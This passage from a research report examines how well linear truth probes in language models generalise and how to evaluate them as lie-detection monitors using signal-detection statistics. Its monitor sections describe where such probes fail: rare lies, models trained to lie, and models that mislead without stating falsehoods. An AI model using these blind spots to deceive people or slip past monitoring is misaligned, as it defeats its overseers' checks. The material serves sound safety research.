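Poulis and colleagues made this comparison with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists was nearly perfect on two-city lists but had an AUROC of about .6 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists reached about .75. Most of the loss therefore comes from limits on what a linear probe can find in the activations, and the rest from a change in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Performance already dropped with three cities. The model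 may not need to count when there are only two, because it can check each fact separately.

Probes work better on simpler combinations of statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and applied them to pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes ranked true pairs above false ones more often than chance for both connectives, though "or" pairs were harder on three topics.

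The probes were also tested on question answering. Each of 2,850 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was paired with one right and one wrong answer. Probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because the model can't answer many MMLU questions, which makes their labels a poor guide to what the model represents. With worked examples in the prompt, the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, and making three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference.

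For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model wrote its own answers, and 55.3% of them were right. The probe labelled 80.3% of the answers true, and 64.1% of those were right. These three numbers imply a hit rate of .93 and a false-alarm rate of .65, which give a d' of 1.10 and a c of −0.92. The threshold was lenient, but the best one would raise accuracy only from 67% to about 71%, so accuracy was limited mainly by how well the probe ranked the answers. A stricter threshold would still help a user who wants to filter out bad answers. At the midpoint (c = 0), the probe would accept 52% of the answers, and about 75% of those would be right.

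### Prompts and conversations

Poulis and colleagues tested how the text around a statement affects probes by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on the bare statements were much worse at ranking the prompted ones at many layers, though their ranking of simple facts about cities recovered after a few layers. Probes trained under differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts when the prompt included the question, but not without it.

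In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black found a case where mainly the threshold fails to transfer. They trained probes on raw text and applied them to statements in a chat format. The AUROC was .92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and .99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B, compared with about .98 for a probe trained and tested in one format. The direction still separated true statements from false ones, but the scores had a different offset, so a threshold set on raw text would have misclassified many statements. At layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, however, the ranking fell to chance. The probes may have transferred better than those of Poulis and colleagues partly because they read the last token of the statement in both formats, whereas Poulis and colleagues read a token after "Answer".

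Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, removed the offset before testing by subtracting the average activation separately for every topic and every conversation format. With balanced classes, this puts zero midway between the average true and average false activations, so a shift in offset can't lower the accuracy. Probes trained on plain statements did well on short conversations that ended with the claim, but poorly when more conversation followed it. The poor results must therefore come mostly from failing to rank true claims above false ones.

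They recovered much of the loss by ending every conversation with a request to consider whether it contains a lie. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from giving all inputs the same ending. The added phrase slightly lowered accuracy on some short conversations. Their method also needs a collection of conversations to compute an average, so someone with a single conversation would need to know the right offset for its format in advance.

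Irrelevant earlier text can also change the score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama-2-7B science questions with a proposed answer, preceded by relevant premises. They measured how far the premises moved the probe's score, then replaced them with random characters or unrelated sentences. For a logistic probe trained without premises, random characters moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premises, and unrelated sentences 0.90 times as far. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

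The probe trained without premises was still 93% accurate. The ratios ignore the direction of each change, so they don't show whether irrelevant text pushes all scores the same way, which would leave the ranking intact, or reorders them. The AUROC with irrelevant text in the prompt would show which of these happens.

In another test, the prompt described a picture and labelled the description correct or incorrect. If "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, then "The children are wet" should be true. For statements that the description supported, the probe's average probability was .67 when the description was labelled correct and .71 when it was labelled incorrect. The probe seems to have responded to whether the statement fitted the description, regardless of how the description was labelled. The statements alone may explain some of this, because in this data set their wording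 partly reveals whether the description supports them.

### Reading a truth probe during role-play

Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that plays a historical figure also represents that figure's beliefs as true. For each of 15 personas, they wrote false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Because the chat format changes the offset, they rescaled the raw scores before interpreting them, so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

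Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the personas raised the falsehoods those personas believe by only 0.05 on this scale. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. By contrast, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly harmful, raised false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended 56% of the false claims in its test. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

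The choice between a frozen and a refitted probe can change the result. After a more intensive kind of character training, modern truths that the persona's era rejected scored lower on a refitted probe but not on the frozen one. The refitted direction had a cosine similarity of only .40 with the original. A separate test of the model's answers supported the refitted probe, because the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

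Sturgeon and colleagues' results give some support to their doubt about whether the probes track belief or only coherence or likelihood. After persona fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the scale. The training had added only 0.05, so they must have averaged about 0.38 beforehand, well above typical falsehoods. Intelligent people once accepted these claims, so a probe that partly tracks plausibility would score them above typical falsehoods.

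As evidence against this concern, Sturgeon and colleagues report that the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −.003. But most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and scores along two such directions can still be correlated if the activations vary along both together.

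### Plausibility can transfer too

Good transfer shows that a probe has learned something more general than the vocabulary of its training topics, but a general plausibility signal would also transfer. The plausibility-only probe described earlier would keep its AUROC of .84 on cities, medicine and trivia if the same shares of true and false statements were plausible in each. Lu's directions transferred between maths and films because they tracked the model's judgement of its own answers.

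Negation is a stronger test than a change of topic. It often reverses the relation between truth and likelihood, but it doesn't reverse the relation between truth and believability. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is both true and easy to believe. Bao and colleagues caution that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

A probe's failure to transfer to new data can be more informative than a success. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that probes trained on sycophancy fail on factual truth. Training on all the domains together still produces a direction that works across them. The activations therefore contain a shared signal, but a probe trained only on facts may not find it.

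### Using a probe as a monitor

A monitor reads a model's replies and flags those that look like lies. A hit is a flagged lie, and a false alarm is a flagged honest reply.

Setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate only on those replies. Honest replies about law, fiction or medicine may score differently. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) separately tests whether the false-alarm rate carries over to new data for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), setting the threshold on one harmless data set and measuring false alarms on another.

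Even a threshold that keeps its false-alarm rate on new data can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a monitor catches 90% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The monitor already ranks replies very well, with a d' of 3.6 and an AUROC of .995. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, which requires a d' of 4.4.

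Small shifts also matter more at strict thresholds. If every score in this example rises by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays at .995, but false alarms increase to about 3,400 and fewer than 3% of alarms are right.

A monitor can still be useful when only 8% of its alarms are correct. A person who checks all 1,089 flagged replies finds 90 lies, while checking the same number at random would find about one. But an alarm would be a bad basis for automatic punishment or for claiming that any particular reply is a lie.

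Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) published a deception probe with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms on ordinary replies. *Did you lie?* could reproduce the probe's reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code. The described method averages token scores over each reply and sets the threshold from those averages, whereas the code sets it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. Token scores usually vary more than averages, so the code's threshold would tend to be stricter and give fewer than 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* also warns that small choices, such as which layer to read, can greatly change the share of lies a probe catches.

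Balanced accuracy averages a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so a probe can score well and still miss many lies. The evaluation's own probe had balanced accuracies from .68 to .93 across the models it lists, on a test with several kinds of deception. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the honest replies, these figures would mean it caught between 37% and 87% of the lies. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

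More specialised probes may help, but sometimes not enough. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUROC on one data set from .374, which is below .5 and so a reversed ranking, to .697. Under the equal-width model, a probe with an AUROC of .697 would still catch only about 6% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Testing a probe for rare events also requires very accurate labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces a collection of 163,016 transcripts and estimates that 0.74% of its labels are wrong. That is low for most purposes, but if 0.74% of the transcripts labelled honest were really lies, a probe that caught 90% of those lies would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.67% even if it made no false alarms.

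A monitor may also detect something other than the failure its user cares about. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the inserted errors with AUROCs above .98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong because of them. A truth probe can likewise miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag such replies.

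## A statistical analysis that separates truth, plausibility and threshold

A researcher with a trained probe and a set of labelled statements can measure how strongly the probe's score depends on truth and on plausibility, and where the threshold lies. The statements must include plausible and implausible examples of both truths and falsehoods, and the probe's layer, weights and threshold must stay the same.

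### The two-by-two analysis

Each statement should first be rated for plausibility by people who don't know the answers, or at least by a model other than the one under study, because a model's own likelihoods partly reflect the facts it has learned. The researcher then divides the statements into a plausible and an implausible group and takes equal numbers of true and false statements from each. Every topic and sentence template should appear in all four combinations of truth and plausibility, since otherwise a difference between topics could look like an effect of plausibility.

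Suppose a probe gives these results:

| | Plausible statements | Implausible statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | .98 | .78 |
| False-alarm rate FA | .69 | .22 |
| H − FA | .29 | .56 |
| d' | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| c | −1.27 | 0 |

The value of d' is practically the same in both columns, although the raw difference between the acceptance rates for true and false statements is almost twice as large when the statements are implausible. Raw differences shrink as both rates approach 1. The similar d' values support the claim that the score separates true from false statements of equal plausibility, about equally well at both levels. However, the probe accepts 69% of plausible falsehoods, which is a problem in practice.

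As in the belief-bias experiments, the difference in c could mean that the threshold is lower for plausible statements or that plausibility raises the scores of truths and falsehoods alike. With a frozen probe and a single threshold, only the second is possible.

Equal values of d' are weak evidence of equal sensitivity unless the cells are large. With 100 statements in each cell, the difference between the two values of d' has a standard error of about 0.37, so the 95% interval is roughly ±0.7. Most of this uncertainty comes from the hit rate of .98, because a few items change z considerably when a rate is near 0 or 1. With 1,000 statements per cell, the interval shrinks to about ±0.23.

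The next step is to compute AUROCs from the scores. If the scores in each cell follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the rates above imply these values:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plausible truths and plausible falsehoods | .86 |
| Implausible truths and implausible falsehoods | .86 |
| All truths and all falsehoods | .82 |
| Plausible truths and implausible falsehoods (agreement set) | .98 |
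| Implausible truths and plausible falsehoods (conflict set) | .58 |

This probe would look nearly useless if scored only on the conflict set and nearly perfect if scored only on the agreement set. In the additive score model, δ is 1.55 and 2β is 1.27, so truth only slightly outweighs plausibility when the two disagree. If the measured AUROCs differ much from the values calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, the assumption that scores are normally distributed is wrong and the measured AUROCs are more reliable.

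All five comparisons reuse the same four groups of statements, so they can't reveal a rival variable that the researcher didn't cross with truth. Detecting one requires a separate conflict set, such as one that pits truth against obedience to instructions.

### The same analysis as a regression

A probit regression gives the same estimates and makes it easy to add further variables. It models the z-value of the probability P that the probe labels a statement true:

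z(P) = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·p + b₃·t·p

Here t and p are +1 or −1, as in the additive score model. Trippas and colleagues show that this is the equal-variance signal detection model in another form. Sensitivity and the criterion follow from the coefficients:

d' = 2(b₁ + b₃·p) and c = −(b₀ + b₂·p)

In the example, b₀ is 0.64, b₁ is 0.78, b₂ is 0.64 and b₃ is 0.003. The interaction b₃ shows whether sensitivity depends on plausibility, and here it is almost zero. An ordinary linear regression on the true-or-false labels would give an interaction of −0.07 from the same rates, because it treats raw differences in acceptance as differences in sensitivity. More data would make this misleading result look more certain without correcting it.

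Linear regression is suitable for the probe's continuous scores:

score = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·p + b₃·t·p + error

Dividing 2b₁ by the standard deviation of the errors gives the average d'. The scores also contain more information than the labels, so using the scores in the example with 100 statements per cell would cut the standard error of the difference in d' from about 0.37 to about 0.23.

For a logistic probe, the researcher should use the weighted sum w·h rather than the probability that the logistic function produces from it. The logistic function compresses differences near 0 and 1, which can create an interaction between truth and plausibility. If the example's average scores were weighted sums, truths and falsehoods would differ by about 1.55 at both levels of plausibility. Applying the logistic function to those averages would change the differences to .26 for plausible statements and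 .37 for implausible ones. The AUROC within each level would stay the same.

The regression can also use graded plausibility ratings and include sentence length, negation or the familiarity of names. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to do the calculation by hand and with a regression in R.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

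Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein. Older men tend to have more PSA and are also more likely to have prostate cancer, so some of the discrimination shown by an ordinary ROC curve for PSA comes from age. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposed comparing each cancer patient only with healthy people of the same age.

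For a truth probe, plausibility replaces age. The researcher finds the percentile of each true statement's score among false statements of equal plausibility. In the example, a plausible true statement with a score of 1.5 is at the 84th percentile of plausible falsehoods, but at the 99th percentile of implausible ones. The average of these percentiles within matched plausibility is the adjusted AUROC, which is the chance that a true statement outscores a false one of equal plausibility. The adjusted ROC curve gives the hit rate when each level of plausibility has its own threshold, set to produce the same chosen false-alarm rate at every level.

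Separate thresholds for plausible and implausible statements can also raise the hit rate without accepting more falsehoods overall. In the example, a single threshold that accepts 10% of all falsehoods would accept 18% of the plausible ones and 2% of the implausible ones, with an overall hit rate of 51%. Separate thresholds that each accept 10% of falsehoods at their plausibility level would raise the hit rate to 61%. Using them requires knowing a statement's plausibility when the probe is in use as well as during testing.

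If plausibility is a graded rating, few falsehoods will have the same rating as a given truth. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, fit a linear regression to the scores of the control group, which here would be the falsehoods. The regression predicts the mean and spread of falsehoods' scores at any plausibility, which can be used to estimate the percentile of any truth's score among equally plausible falsehoods. This works only where the ratings of truths and falsehoods overlap. If no falsehood is as plausible as the most plausible truths, the percentiles for those truths depend on extending the regression line beyond the data.

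Adjustment is still necessary when the test set is balanced. Janes and Pepe illustrate this with a study of 429 men who developed prostate cancer and 1,287 who didn't, in which each patient was matched with three controls within a year of his age. Matching kept age differences between the two groups from inflating PSA's measured accuracy, but PSA still varied with age within each group, which lowered the pooled ROC curve. After adjustment for age, PSA detected 18% of the cancers at a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and 27% at a rate of 5%, both of which correspond to a d' of about 1.0. Pooling has the same effect in this report's example, where the AUROC is .82 pooled and .86 adjusted.

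When sensitivity differs between levels of plausibility, the adjusted curve is an average of the curves for each level, weighted by each level's share of the true statements. Suppose the AUROC is .60 for plausible statements and .95 for implausible ones, and 90% of the truths are plausible. The adjusted AUROC is then .64. If the researcher instead ranked each falsehood among equally plausible truths, the weights would be each level's share of the false statements. With 90% of the falsehoods implausible, the result would be .92. Reporting the two levels separately is better in such a case. Janes and colleagues also describe a regression that lets the ROC curve vary with the covariate and tests for the same interaction as b₃.

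An adjusted AUROC also differs from the AUROC of a classifier that uses both the probe score and plausibility. Janes and Pepe give an example in which the covariate has a d' of 1.5, the score has a d' of 0.5, and their correlation within each class is .1. The best combination has an AUROC of .86, but nearly all of that comes from the covariate. The score's adjusted AUROC is only .60.

### What adjustment cannot do

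Like matching, adjustment removes only the part of plausibility that the ratings capture. Let r be the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance within each class that reflects real differences in plausibility. Let G be the average difference in plausibility between truths and falsehoods in the full collection, and let w be the effect of one unit of plausibility on the score. A linear adjustment leaves w·G·(1 − r) of the plausibility effect in the score difference, where it looks like an effect of truth.

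The researcher can calculate how unreliable the ratings would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose that truths score 0.5 higher than falsehoods after adjustment, that each unit of rated plausibility raises the score by 0.6, and that truths are 2 units more plausible on average. Plausibility alone could account for the 0.5 if the reliability were (0.6 × 2)/(0.6 × 2 + 0.5), or .71. The researcher can use a second, independent set of ratings to estimate the actual reliability and to check the crossed design. If truths get higher second ratings than falsehoods from the same plausibility group, the groups aren't really balanced.

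Better ratings don't help if plausibility is partly a result of truth. People often find a claim believable because they have read similar claims, and what they read is often true. Adjusting for plausibility then removes some of the truth signal along with the confounding. In another example from Janes and Pepe, the score and the covariate each have a d' of 1.5 (an AUROC of .86), and their correlation within each class is .9. Adjustment lowers the score's d' to 0.34 and its AUROC to .60.

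In that example, the covariate might be a confounder that the score merely reproduces, or a consequence of truth that carries the same information as the score. The data would be identical, so choosing between these interpretations depends on what the researcher knows about how the statements and ratings were produced. Either way, the adjusted AUROC measures only how well the score distinguishes true from false statements that people find equally believable.

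For some statements, the experimenter can stop truth from affecting the plausibility ratings by having people rate predictions before the outcomes are known. A probe can later score the same predictions in a model whose training data include the outcomes.

### Unequal variances and "non-parametric" indices

When true and false items have unequal spread, d' depends on the threshold, as Kornbrot (2005) also notes in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*. A common alternative is d_a, which averages the two variances:

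d_a = (mean of true items − mean of false items)/√((σ²_true + σ²_false)/2)

For the earlier probe with a z-ROC slope of 0.6, d' is 1.2 at one threshold and 2.0 at another, but d_a is 1.46 at both. Under the bell-curve model, the AUROC equals Φ(d_a/√2) even when the spreads differ.

If the researcher has only one pair of rates but knows the slope s from elsewhere,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s·z(FA))

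The slope can change the conclusion of the two-by-two analysis. The two points in the worked example lie on a line with a slope of almost exactly 1, which is consistent with equal spread and equal sensitivity. But if the full ROC curves had a slope of 0.8 at both levels of plausibility, the same rates would give a d_a of 1.83 for plausible statements and 1.53 for implausible ones. Sensitivity would then differ between the two levels even though the values of d' are equal.

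The formula is easy to get wrong. Cacioli defines s as this report does, as the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal, but prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio. Comparing d_a with the AUROC can reveal such errors, as well as scores that don't follow bell curves. For Mistral 7B, one of Cacioli's models, the reported d_a of 1.97 implies an AUROC of .92, but the measured AUROC was .713. Cacioli warns that nearly empty bins inflated this model's d_a, but even the lowest estimate from bins with equal numbers of answers, 1.45, implies an AUROC of .85. Researchers can compute both standard deviations directly from a probe's scores, so they don't need bins.

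Confidence ratings make unequal variance in the evidence harder to interpret. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau (2014) simulated observers whose evidence had unequal variances. An equal-variance model fitted the data well if it let confidence be more accurate for one answer than for the other. An unequal-variance model likewise fitted data from simulated equal-variance observers whose confidence differed in accuracy between answers. An asymmetrical ROC curve from a language model's stated confidence could therefore come from unequal variance in the evidence or from how the language model rates its confidence in each answer.

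Some researchers avoid d' by using A', an index that people often call non-parametric. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point, by averaging the largest and smallest areas that straight lines through that point allow. When H is at least as large as FA,

A' = .5 + (H − FA)(1 + H − FA)/(4H(1 − FA))

In the worked example, A' is .81 for plausible statements and .86 for implausible ones, so it shows a difference in sensitivity where d' shows none. Both results depend on assumptions. Many ROC curves pass through any one point, so calculating an area from a single point requires assuming one of them. Swets therefore argues that no analysis of such data is model-free. Maniscalco and Lau suggest plotting all the pairs of rates that give an index the same value and comparing that curve with real ROC curves. If the shapes differ, the index mixes sensitivity with bias. The AUROC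 of a probe's full set of scores avoids this problem because it uses the observed curve.

### Extreme rates, grouped items and selection

A common remedy for rates of 0 or 1 is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "true" labels and 1 to the number of statements before calculating each rate. Researchers should apply it to every cell, including those without extreme rates, to treat all conditions alike.

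The correction puts a ceiling on d' that depends on the size of the test set. A perfect probe gets a d' of 3.96 with 20 true and 20 false statements, 5.16 with 100 of each, and 6.58 with 1,000 of each. Two probes at the ceiling may differ in ways the test can't detect. Just below the ceiling, d' is unstable. With 20 plausible truths, the corrected z(H) is 1.98 if the probe accepts all of them and 1.47 if it misses one. An apparent interaction between truth and plausibility can therefore depend on a single statement. Using harder items solves this better than changing the correction.

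Standard errors also have to account for statements that share a template, a subject or an argument structure. Villuri and colleagues' 600 arguments, for example, came from 30 structures. If the scores of any two arguments with the same structure had a correlation of .2, the 600 arguments would give as much information about the average score as 125 independent arguments (600/(1 + 19 × .2)). Standard errors that ignored the grouping would be less than half as large as they should be.

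One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The researcher draws structures at random with replacement, keeps all the statements from each one drawn, recomputes every measure, and repeats this many times. Janes and colleagues use this method for hearing tests on 5,056 ears from 2,741 children, resampling children because a child's two ears tend to give similar results. If statements share both structures and topics, a hierarchical regression can include a separate deviation for each structure and each topic.

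Resampling doesn't correct for choosing the best layer on the test data. For a useless score, the AUROC on 100 true and 100 false statements has a standard error of .041. If 32 layers gave independent useless scores, the best would have an expected AUROC of about .58. With a conflict set of 20 truths and 20 falsehoods, it would be about .69. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The layer, token position and threshold should therefore be chosen using a separate set of statements that shares no templates or subjects with the test set.

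Pooling unlike topics can produce a false interaction between truth and plausibility, even in a perfectly crossed design. Suppose a probe has a d' of 1.55 on every topic. Among implausible statements, the threshold is at the midpoint for all topics. Among plausible statements, it is 1 standard deviation below the midpoint for half the topics and 1 above it for the rest. Pooling the topics gives a d' of 1.55 for implausible statements but only 0.97 for plausible ones. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error. To correct it, analysts can calculate d' and the AUROC within each topic before averaging, or let the regression's intercept and plausibility coefficient vary by topic.
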